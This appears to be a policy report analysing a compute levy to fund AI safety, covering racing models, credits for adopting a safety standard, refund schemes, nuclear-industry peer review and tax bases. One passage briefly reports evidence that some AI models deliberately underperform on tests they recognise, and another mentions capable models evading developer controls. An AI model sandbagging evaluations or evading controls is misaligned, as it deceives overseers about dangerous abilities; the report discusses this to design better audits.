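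Restricting resources can reduce safety when there are few firms. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, explains that extra resources may improve safety in such a market because developers can spend more on both safety and capability. By the same reasoning, a levy would make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms, but safer in one above the critical size. It would delay AGI in both.

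Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is close to the opposite of a uniform levy, and it has a serious drawback that the model doesn't include: a few protected companies would have more power over customers and governments. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that public investment in a cautious AI project, or a way for firms to commit themselves, can improve outcomes in some circumstances.

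It is hard to tell whether the real industry is above or below the critical size. The Harris School of Public Policy says the model helps explain why some company heads warn about AI while racing to build it. That behavior fits a market above the critical size, but it also fits a company head who thinks disaster is possible, expects AGI to be hugely profitable on balance, and would like common rules. Such a company could be below the critical size, where a levy does harm.

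The two models therefore differ on what a designer most needs to know. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it is how fast safety becomes harder as AI improves, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it is how many firms are racing and what they expect to gain. A designer who measured one of these perfectly could still get the sign of the levy's effect wrong.

### Time and customers

In both models firms decide once, so they cannot use a delay to learn and change course. Fudenberg and Koh draw this contrast between their work and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The contrast matters for a levy because safety knowledge may keep growing while capability research slows.

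Gan does not study a levy, but his equations can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Doubling the pace of capability research at a given level of AI takes four times the compute. If a levy halved every developer's compute and they divided it as before, his takeoff period would last 22.1 months instead of 18. Safety learning would continue at the same rate, because in the model it depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. The delay would grow from almost nothing at the first levels of capability to about four months by the end, so developers would gain the most extra learning time before the most capable systems arrived.

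However, the developers in Gan's model ignore customer revenue, so with half the chips they would replace nearly all of the lost research compute by taking it from customers, and their research would continue at almost the same speed. Real companies need customer revenue and could not divert that much compute, but a levy that falls mainly on customers would still slow capability research much less than one would expect from its rate.

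### Exempting safety compute

A government could favor safety research directly by charging only for compute used to improve performance. This would make an hour of safety research cheaper relative to an hour of capability research, which a uniform levy cannot do.

Jensen and colleagues do not model an exemption for safety compute, but their equations can include one if safety and performance compute have separate prices. If the price of performance compute doubles and the price of safety compute stays the same, the chance of disaster in the two invented examples falls from 19.0 percent to 16.5 percent when the trade-off is steep and to 17.2 percent when it is mild. With α and β at 0.5, a levy with this exemption improves safety for any θ above zero, so the government no longer needs to know whether θ is above 1. If θ were below zero, the levy would still do harm, because it would hold back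 performance that makes systems safer.

Developers in these examples do slightly less safety research (11 and 8 percent less) than before the levy, because weaker systems are easier to make safe. The exemption still prevents the much larger cuts that a uniform levy causes.

All this assumes that an inspector can tell the two kinds of work apart. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably may both prevent accidents and make the model easier to sell, so a developer could honestly put that work in either category.

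If safety research were exempt from the levy, Anthropic would have a financial reason to choose it, and could also reclassify the dual-purpose work that it has so far counted as capability research. A developer that spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI has committed to do in 2026, could relabel $5 billion of capability research as safety research and save $50 million under a 1 percent levy or $1 billion under a 20 percent levy. The incentive to relabel is therefore strongest when the rate is high enough to slow developers down. The levy would not discourage any additional capability research that a developer could label as safety research, because that research would cost no more than before.

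Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, argue that tax policy can become a powerful tool for safer AI because developers spend so little on safety. They also criticize "safety-washing", initiatives that make a company look safer than it is. Exempting safety work from a compute levy could encourage such initiatives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects competition to produce considerable safety investment against many kinds of accident, so an exemption would also reward companies for work they would have done anyway. The paper finds neglect mainly in research on rare catastrophes.

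A narrow exemption would reduce both problems. It might cover only compute used by outside evaluators or for a published list of tests for catastrophic risks. An inspector could check these uses more easily, and customers already pay for fewer of them. But new kinds of safety research would not be on the list, so the levy would discourage them along with capability research.

### How to test the predictions

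The most useful evidence would be developers' own records of how much compute they used for safety, capability and customers each quarter, and what they paid for it. A researcher could then see how safety work changed when the price did. They could compare developers whose cloud contracts came up for renewal during a chip shortage with others that had already fixed their prices. This would be better than simply comparing years, because prices, capabilities and public worry about AI can all change together.

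The available figures are not enough to predict how developers would respond if compute cost more. Anthropic's estimate of its safety share covers a single week, so it cannot be used to measure a response to prices. Gan's 5 percent safety share is an assumption, and Jensen and colleagues did not estimate α, β or θ from what companies had spent. A regulator considering a levy could ask companies for several years of spending records before setting a rate.

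Researchers need to know how safe the systems were as well as how much developers spent, since in the examples above the safety share moved the wrong way. They could apply the same safety method with different amounts of compute to models of different ability, then measure how often each model failed. If stronger models need much more safety compute to reach the same failure rate, θ is high and a uniform levy looks better.

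There is a little evidence of this kind, but it is old. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew larger. That suggests a mild trade-off, in which more expensive compute would reduce safety. But refusing harmful requests is quite different from stopping a capable model that tries to evade its developer's controls, where greater ability may make safety much harder. The value of θ could easily differ between these risks, so a levy might reduce one while increasing the other.

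Experiments with people could test the strategic part. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did not buy anything, but a new version could give players a budget to divide between speed and safety, and vary the price at random. This would show whether people in a race respond to costs as the models predict, though not whether companies with shareholders and billions of dollars at stake would.

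A government could also learn how developers respond by introducing the levy at different dates for different types of chip or data centre. It would have to measure safety before the first date. Developers might move their work to chips or data centres that were still untaxed, and if they moved capability research first, the early results would overstate how well the levy worked.

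## Tying the levy to adoption of the standard

Charging every developer more for compute has an uncertain effect on safety. A government can act more directly by making each developer's levy depend on whether it has adopted the standard.

### How large the credit has to be

The four developers in the earlier example each spend $10 billion a year on compute, so every percentage point of levy costs each of them $100 million. Suppose all four owe a 5 percent levy whether or not they adopt the standard. In the assurance game, adopting the standard before its rivals costs a developer $550 million. The levy doesn't change that amount, because the developer owes the same $500 million either way.

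Only developers that adopt the standard receive the levy credit, so its full value adds to the gain from adopting. The table shows the credit at which a developer breaks even, as a share of its compute spending.

| Rivals that have adopted | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 7% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 3 | None needed | 1% |

In the assurance game, a credit just above 5.5 percent makes adopting the standard worthwhile even for a lone developer, so all four adopt it, whatever they expect the others to do. Each then gains $50 million a year by keeping to the standard, so the government can drop the credit and the part of the levy that it offset. In the prisoner's dilemma, the credit must exceed 7 percent at the start. It can shrink as developers join, but it must stay above 1 percent permanently, or each of them would gain by leaving.

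These are large credits. Halving a 1 percent levy for adopters would give each of the four developers only $50 million, which isn't enough to keep even the last one in the standard if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A smaller credit can still help developers that nearly trust each other. Without a credit, a developer that expects its rivals to move together will adopt the standard only if it is about 92 percent sure that they will too. A credit of 2.5 percent lowers that threshold to 50 percent.

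### Keeping some revenue

If the government sets the levy at 6 percent and gives adopters a full credit, it collects $2.4 billion a year from the four developers when none of them adopts the standard, and nothing when they all do. A fund for public safety work would run out of money just as the standard succeeded, and its officials would have a reason to tolerate a few non-adopters.

The remedy is to split the levy in two. Every developer pays 1 percent, with no credit, and non-adopters pay a surcharge on top.

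| Annual revenue from the four | 6% levy, full credit | 1% charge, 6% surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | $2.4bn | $2.8bn |
| Two adopt | $1.2bn | $1.6bn |
| All adopt | $0 | $400m |

The 1 percent charge doesn't affect the decision to adopt, since everyone owes it. It also leaves the developers better off than they were without the scheme. In the assurance game each gains $350 million a year when all four adopt, and keeps $250 million after the charge. In the prisoner's dilemma each keeps $100 million, before counting anything that the public safety work is worth to it. (The surcharge there would have to start above 7 percent.)

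The surcharge can follow the first table and fall with each adoption. In the assurance game it reaches zero once all four developers have adopted the standard, but it should stay in the law. If one developer later dropped out, each of the other three would lose $150 million a year by staying, and they could drop out too unless the surcharge came back automatically.

Splitting the levy also avoids much of the trouble with a uniform one. Once every developer has adopted the standard, compute costs only 1 percent more, an increase that barely changed the risk of disaster in the examples based on Jensen and colleagues' model. Until then, a developer that has not adopted pays more for compute than rivals that have, and Jensen and colleagues found that a developer at such a disadvantage may cut corners to keep up. Announcing the surcharge a year ahead would give all developers time to adopt before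 anyone owed it.

### Giving the surcharge to the developers that adopt

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large combustion plants for their nitrogen oxide emissions and returned nearly all the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy they produce. The scheme therefore moves money from plants that emit more than average per unit of energy to plants that emit less. *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* (Sterner and Höglund, 2000) puts the revenue at about $80 million a year and the cost of running the scheme at 0.2 to 0.3 percent of that.

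Refunds make a high charge easier to pass, because the industry as a whole gets its money back. Sweden's refunded charge on NOx emissions also seems to have worked. Emission rates fell quickly, and *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) found that the charge had a significant effect on the adoption of equipment that cleans exhaust gases after combustion.

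But Sweden had hundreds of plants. If a firm has a share *s* of the industry's output, it gets back that share of whatever it pays, so a charge of *t* per unit of pollution gives it an incentive of only

*t* × (1 – *s*).

With hundreds of plants, *s* is usually tiny, which is why Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006) say in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* that a refunded charge works like a tax as long as there are many producers. But with four equal developers, *s* is a quarter, so the surcharge is a quarter weaker.

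The result changes if only adopters get the refund. Suppose the surcharge is 1.8 percent, or $180 million per developer. The first developer to adopt avoids its own $180 million surcharge and receives $180 million from each of the other three. Its total gain is $720 million, more than the $550 million it loses by adopting alone. The second also avoids $180 million and receives half of the $360 million paid by the remaining two, for a total of $360 million, which is slightly more than its $350 million loss.

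| Who gets the surcharge | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| A public fund | 5.5% | 7% |
| All four developers equally | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Adopters only | 1.75% | 2.5% |

The table gives the surcharge above which a developer does better by adopting the standard, whatever its rivals do. Refunds to adopters lower this threshold by about two thirds, which is a big advantage because a legislature is much more likely to accept a surcharge of 2 percent than one of 6 percent.

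The drawback is that early adopters earn money from holdouts. With a surcharge of 1.8 percent, the first adopter's refund falls from $540 million to $180 million when a second developer joins. It gains $300 million from the rival's better safety and its own smaller competitive disadvantage, so it is $60 million worse off. It would still prefer all four developers to join, but until they do, it has a motive to slow the process of joining. The refunds also use up the whole surcharge, so public safety work would still need the separate 1 percent charge.

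Sterner and Höglund also warn that firms may join a refund scheme just to collect the money. A company whose models pose little risk could meet an AI safety standard cheaply and take a share of the refunds. A scheme would limit this if it paid refunds in proportion to the compute on which a developer would otherwise owe the surcharge.

### Starting only when enough have joined

A government could instead write the standard and the levy so that neither takes effect until a minimum number of developers have signed. A developer can then sign without the risk of having to comply alone.

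If the agreement takes effect only when all four developers sign, a developer that refuses gets nothing. If all four sign, each gains $350 million a year in the assurance game or $200 million in the prisoner's dilemma, so all four should sign in either case. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would then gain $100 million by breaking the agreement, so a surcharge above 1 percent is still needed. That is far less than the 7 percent needed to get developers to join one at a time.

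Requiring all four developers to sign, though, gives each a veto, which one could use to demand a weaker standard. Requiring only three removes the veto. This works in the assurance game because three adopters each come out $50 million ahead even if the fourth stays out, and the fourth then gains by joining. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three would each lose $100 million, so they would not sign.

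Bringing the levy into force only once enough countries have joined can also reassure governments, since a country that acts alone raises costs for its own developers and not for foreign ones. The threshold should be a share of the world's frontier compute rather than a number of countries, because ten countries with few chips could otherwise bring the levy into force without covering a single frontier developer. Members would also have to accept one another's certificates. International banking rules work roughly like this, with a committee that sets standards and national supervisors that apply them. However, one lax supervisor could sell easily earned certificates to developers everywhere.

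If the levy can't start until adoption of the standard reaches a minimum level, it may be delayed for years. One compromise is to start the 1 percent charge immediately and delay only the surcharge.

### Who certifies a developer

In the example, a 6 percent surcharge makes a certificate worth $600 million a year to each developer, so the choice of certifier matters a great deal. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the White House Accord creates no government certification process.

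Letting companies assess themselves has a poor record in finance. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied self-policing in several industries after the 2010 spill. It describes a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after banks had badly underestimated the danger of a housing slump, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

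California has started to build an alternative under SB 813, signed in September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these auditors charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set suspension procedures that take account of conflicts of interest and misleading reports. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

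Developers don't have to use these auditors, and they gain little from a good report. Under an earlier draft of the law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. A levy credit could reward developers for a good report and, unlike the presumption, would not make it harder for victims to sue.

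A big reward for passing an audit puts pressure on the auditor. Even if the auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, a developer that fails can hire a more lenient one the next year. The government could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from the 1 percent charge, and having a second team repeat some of their work.

### Passing without becoming safer

A developer might also meet the standard's formal requirements and earn the credit without reducing the risk much. It could train a model on the published tests, so that the model passes them but fails slightly different ones. If the standard covers only released models, the developer could keep its most dangerous systems for internal use. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that such internal systems are among the least regulated and often the most capable. He also cites evidence that some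 models deliberately do badly on tests they recognise, which could hide a dangerous ability.

Mehta borrows his remedies from banking regulation. One is to count hours of adversarial testing according to who did the testing and what they could see:

credited hours = hours × independence × access.

Access is weighted 1 if the testers can examine the model's internals and 0.2 if they can only send it questions. A thousand hours of testing by fully independent experts count as 1,000 hours with full access and 200 without it. If a developer's own staff had full access and an illustrative independence score of 0.3, their thousand hours would count as 300. Mehta describes his access weights as placeholders and would give less credit for testing the same areas again. He accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer, so hours alone should not qualify a model for a certificate.

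Mehta also prefers requirements that track recent measurements over time to a single cut-off. This is good advice for a levy. If the pass mark is 70 and a developer scores 69, one more point is worth $600 million a year to the developer, however it gains that point. A credit that rises gradually with the score makes the point worth much less. Mehta would keep an exception for sudden danger, and a levy could do the same by suspending the credit as soon as a model showed a specified dangerous capability.

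### Standards that shut out newcomers

Large developers know the most about the technology, so they will inevitably help write the standard, and they may write one that suits them. Suppose a start-up spends $500 million a year on compute. Meeting the standard would cost it $200 million, the same as each of the big four, while a 6 percent surcharge would cost it $30 million, so it will pay the surcharge and ignore the standard. If the big developers then add a test that costs $50 million, that is half a percent of each one's compute spending and 10 percent of the start-up's.

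Mehta would tie the duties to a model's capability and reach, so small and open-source projects would have lighter duties. This seems better than exempting companies by size, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and exempting developers that are behind in a race can make the race more dangerous. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must publish its criteria and review them regularly.

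None of this guarantees that a start-up will have much influence over a committee full of its largest rivals. It might be more practical to protect start-ups by spending some of the 1 percent levy on building tests that anyone can run for free, which would cut the fixed cost of complying.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

US nuclear power has had a broadly similar system for more than four decades. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission* warned that obeying regulations alone does not guarantee safety, and said the industry should set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

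The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes INPO's inspections around 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of them were permanent staff, and most of the rest were on loan from the industry, some just for that visit. They spent two weeks at the plant and avoided checklists, which encourage box-ticking.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president read the grades to the heads of all 26 utilities at a private meeting, where the head of any company with a 4 had to explain it. Michael Morris, who ran one of the utilities, told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's chief calls, "you call him back immediately".

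The grades also affected what a utility paid for insurance. Fertel (2009), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that INPO shared its assessments with the industry's mutual insurer, which used them as one source for each company's rating. This resembles a levy credit, except that the insurer had its own money at stake and so had reason to judge the plants accurately. Fertel, who led the industry's lobby group, also described a shared liability fund, under which the owners of all 104 reactors could have to pay up to $100.6 million per reactor after a serious accident at any one of them. Each utility therefore had a direct financial interest in other utilities' safety, which AI developers mostly lack.

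World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports large performance gains, citing figures from INPO's head, Jim Ellis. A typical reactor produced 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The figures come from the industry, and federal regulators tightened their own rules and inspections over the same period. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did link INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Nobody has separated the effect of the insurance rating from the effect of facing one's peers in a private meeting.

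#### Would it work among competitors?

INPO's founders hardly competed with each other. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, note that regulated utilities ran the nuclear power industry for its first four decades. A utility with its own region and regulated prices lost little by helping another.

From the late 1990s, about half of the reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, so the contrast with AI is weaker than it looks. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the sales. For example, fires and unplanned power changes became less common, though these events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Competition does not seem to have damaged a safety system that was already in place.

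That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether competitors would have created the system in the first place. Hausman also thinks the result depended on a strong regulator that could close an unsafe plant, which made accidents very expensive for an owner with electricity to sell. A power company that stops for repairs loses weeks of sales, whereas a developer that delays a model may lose its lead.

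Reactors also change far more slowly than AI models, so an inspection every two years can remain useful until the next one. An engineer on loan to inspect another nuclear plant can bring back a better maintenance routine, but one on loan from a rival AI developer might bring back the design of an unreleased model. Oil & Gas Journal raised the same concern, along with antitrust concerns, when the spill commission cited INPO as an example for oil companies. AI developers would probably need full-time inspectors who have no job at a competitor to return to.

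INPO keeps its grades from the public, which may make it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes. A tax authority could not copy this secrecy either. A developer that owes an extra $600 million because of a grade will want to challenge it in court, and its staff will be careful about what they tell the inspector. It might be better to keep confidential peer review separate from the audit that decides the credit.

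INPO is also having trouble recruiting new companies. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others were considering it, but an adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework that might not suit small reactors. INPO concedes that it developed around large conventional reactors. Insurers may push the new companies towards INPO, because they consult its practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

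## Deciding what the levy falls on and collecting it

The 1 percent charge and the surcharge in the four-developer example are percentages of each company's spending on compute. A law has to base the levy on something officials can count, and this spending is hard to tax directly. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that their parent companies own, so they receive no bill, and two companies that rent the same chip may pay different prices for it.

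### Six candidate bases

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey from Vanderbilt University, lists options ranging from data-centre electricity to inherited wealth. The table compares six possible bases for a safety levy.

| Base | Who pays | Who can measure it | Whom it catches by mistake | What efficiency gains do to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Data-centre owners or importers | Chip makers, customs | Universities, hospitals and weather services that buy the same chips | A flat charge per chip shrinks relative to the work each chip does |
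| Chip-hours used | Data-centre operators, who pass it on | Operators, from usage and billing records | Small firms that rent a few chips | Faster chips and better software need fewer hours |
| Training operations | Developers | Mostly the developers themselves | Few, if the threshold is high | Better methods need fewer operations |
| Data-centre power | Data-centre operators | Electricity companies | Banks and hospitals with servers in the same building | Chips do more work per kilowatt-hour |
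| Tokens sold | Customers, through the developer | Developers or their cloud companies | Every school or business that uses a chatbot | Falling prices make a fixed charge per token heavier |
| Developer revenue | Developers | Auditors, tax offices | Small sellers of AI products | Little |

Chips are the easiest to count. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. But a charge at purchase misses every chip already installed, which favours companies that bought early. It also raises less than a charge on use at the same rate. If a chip costs $30,000, runs for five years and rents for $2 an hour, 1 percent of the purchase price raises 0.7 cents per hour, while 1 percent of the rent raises 2 cents. The charge on rent raises more because rent also covers power, buildings and networks.

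A levy on training operations, the individual calculations that go into making a model, would miss most compute, which goes to experiments, serving customers and work after the main training run. It would also give developers a reason to shift even more compute to those uses, although training operations look like the most precise target. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform that many, at a cost of about $140 million. A 1 percent charge on that run would bring in $1.4 million, while 1 percent of everything Anthropic spent on compute in half a year is about $90 million.

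Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that utilities already meter electricity but that AI's share of it is hard to separate. For example, a search engine's servers answer queries and also produce data that later trains models. Faivre and Cen also distinguish a charge on electricity used from one on capacity reserved. Ohio requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted power capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A levy on reserved capacity would similarly raise steady revenue, but it would still charge non-AI customers in the same data centre, such as a bank.

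A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked how anyone would identify a token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that a provider can redefine the token, and cites an estimate that the price per token has fallen by a factor of about 200 a year. At that pace, a charge of $1 per million tokens that starts at 10 percent of a $10 price would be 20 times the price a year later.

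*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, avoids this by setting the tax as a percentage of the customer's bill. That is close to a tax on revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* prefers a revenue tax and discusses a rate of about 3 percent. Revenue is easy to audit when a company sells only AI, but Google also uses its models to improve search and other products, so its accountants would have to decide how much of the income from those products to attribute to AI. A revenue levy also misses any model that a developer keeps for its own use.

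Several economists would rather tax what customers buy than the compute behind it. Brookings' *Future tax policy* argues that compute taxes discourage the building of data centres, and the Cato Institute (2026) argues that a tax on inputs builds up through every later stage of production. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls such a tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance. These are strong objections to funding the general budget with a compute tax. They are weaker against a 1 percent charge that pays for managing a risk compute helps to create, especially when that risk can arise before a developer has sold anything.

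Chip-hours seem the best base for that charge. They cover both rented and owned chips, whether used for research or sales. They can also be weighted by performance, in H100-equivalents, so that faster chips do not erode the base, though the weights would need regular updates.

A free allowance would protect most organisations that the levy isn't aimed at. If every organisation could use the equivalent of 50,000 H100s without charge, a hospital or university would normally owe nothing. The five large developers in Epoch AI's estimates would still pay on about 96 percent of their combined compute. Because everyone gets the allowance, a company that crosses the threshold would also avoid a sudden jump in its bill.

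### What lawmakers have proposed

The best-known American proposals would spend the money on things other than safety standards. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would use a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public investment fund. Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centres to help affected communities and workers (Gordon and Patel, *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*). His plan, a draft paper from August 2026, would also end federal tax breaks for data centres, including the immediate write-off of equipment (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*).

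Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund is closest in form to a safety levy, because technology companies would pay into a dedicated fund. But the money would go towards workers, infrastructure and environmental damage, and the Tax Foundation notes that the proposal does not specify the tax. Virginia has come closest to taxing compute. Its lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen.

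A federal levy would have a procedural advantage over most laws, which need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, as Faivre and Cen point out. The safety standard probably could not pass this way, because its effect on the budget would be incidental. Congress might therefore enact the levy without the standard that its surcharge depends on.

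### Should customers or capability research give way?

A levy takes money from developers, but extra safety research in their own laboratories also requires chips. Gan compares diverting those chips from serving customers with diverting them from capability research. The starting split is again 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The regulator in the model tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe without customers losing service worth more than 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18-month takeoff period.

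In the baseline, taking a chip from capability research cuts the hazard by about 25 percent more than taking one from customers, because slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips they will get once capability research no longer needs them.

How much customers lose from that wait depends on how many of those chips they could use. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the takeoff period ends, waiting harms them more than giving up the extra safety compute now. Below that level, taking it from capability research does less harm. If all the freed chips can serve customers, their share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent, so the extra safety compute should come from them. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent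 and the compute should come from capability research.

When the levy takes compute only from customers, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Much of this reduction comes from acting early, because early safety knowledge reduces all the later risks. The developer starts with over a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the midpoint of capability progress. A constant safety share of about 15 percent takes as much from customers but leaves the risk at 58 percent. If the regulator could also cut capability research, the best rule Gan tested would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point.

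If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, the same kind of policy lowers it to 14 percent. The threshold stays at 63.5 percent, though other inputs can change it.

| Change to the scenario | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their service | 106.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
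| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Extra service loses value to customers much faster | 239.9% |

Customers cannot use more than 100 percent of the compute, so if the threshold is above that, capability research is the cheaper source whatever happens to the freed chips. The same is true at the baseline budget once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute.

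Gan thinks Anthropic is past that threshold, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users. Without them the share is about 66 percent, and without safety research it is roughly 62 percent, which is just below the threshold even before subtracting Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude. Gan accepts that the true share could be below the threshold. The baseline answer would apply to OpenAI, where research took about half of compute in 2025, so the model doesn't give one answer for the whole industry.

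### What this means for the charge

Finding that customers are the better source of compute is not enough to justify a levy on tokens. Gan's model has no prices, and its regulator directly sets how many chips go to each use. In the 51 percent case, capability research keeps exactly half of compute throughout. A token levy only makes serving customers less profitable, so a developer in a race might respond by moving chips from customers to capability research, which is the opposite of what the regulator wanted.

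A levy on research compute alone would encourage developers to shift compute from research to serving customers. That would suit cases where capability research should be reduced, but the tax office would have to tell the two uses apart. This is getting harder because developers now run finished models to write code, generate training data and carry out experiments, and in a data centre that work can look much like answering a customer's question.

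The choice of which compute to levy also affects the rate. To raise $90 million from Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, a government could have charged 1 percent on all compute, about 3.8 percent on the compute that served paying customers, or about 1.4 percent on the remaining compute.

The 1 percent charge should apply equally to all compute, since the evidence doesn't show which use should be cut. If the government later decides that customers or capability research should get fewer chips, it can write that into the safety standard, where an auditor can check the result.

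### Charges that governments already make

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. That December, President Trump announced that the government would take 25 percent of sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Collecting from two sellers is simple, but the legal basis for these payments was disputed from the start. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging fees for export licence applications. The companies best placed to sue had little reason to, because they wanted the licences.

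In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, but exempted those going to American data centres. Chips made in Taiwan that pass through the country on their way to China can therefore incur an import duty. This gives the charge a firmer legal basis, although critics can still argue that it is an export tax in substance. Ramzanali lists a chip tariff and an export fee among the options and warns that the authority for some of the taxes is contested. None of the money from the chip sales is reserved for AI safety. A safety levy would be more legally secure if Congress explicitly approved it, and it should fall on domestic use rather than exports.

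The European Union's supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act is closer in purpose. The European Commission charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. The fee rises with a service's number of users and is capped at 0.05 percent of the provider's worldwide annual net income.

Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission counted users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for 2023 but did not reject the fee itself. It held that the counting method was so essential that the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, a formal rule that the European Parliament and member states can block, instead of in the individual fee decisions. The court left the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. A government planning a compute levy should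 therefore define a chip-hour, and set the weights for different chips, in the law or in formal rules before it sends the first bill.

Under the cap, a company without a profit pays nothing, and Meta complained that this shifted costs onto other companies. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so a compute levy with the same cap would collect nothing from some of the developers it is meant to cover.

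The RAISE Act comes closest to a safety levy on AI developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a rulemaking office in New York's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). National Law Review puts the revenue threshold at $500 million a year. Subdivision 4 of the disclosure section, in the text published by the New York State Senate, requires the department to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law. A developer that doesn't pay on time faces further penalties under the next subdivision.

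The assessment is compulsory, falls only on frontier developers and pays for safety oversight. But its total cannot exceed the cost of administration, so it will not fund research. Subdivision 4 does not state what the shares are proportional to. If the office chose compute, New York would have a very small compute levy. For example, if the office cost $20 million a year and the law covered the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, shares based on compute would be about $5.7 million for OpenAI and $2 million for SpaceXAI, compared with $4 million each if the shares were equal.

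### Collecting from whoever runs the chips

A levy on chip-hours should have one payer for each chip, most obviously the company that operates the data centre, because it knows which chips it has and who used them. When Anthropic rents chips from Google or Amazon, the cloud company pays the levy and adds it to the bill, with the free allowance applied once to Anthropic's total. A company that uses its own chips files its own return. *Position* gives cloud companies a similar role as collectors for its token tax.

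According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main gap in cloud records is that each provider sees only its own customers, and no billing system covers chips that a company runs on its own premises. A customer can also split its work among several providers. That would save nothing under a uniform charge, but if the levy had a free allowance, the customer could claim one from each provider. To prevent this, providers would have to identify customers in the same way and report to one tax office, which would add up each customer's hours, including those of its subsidiaries.

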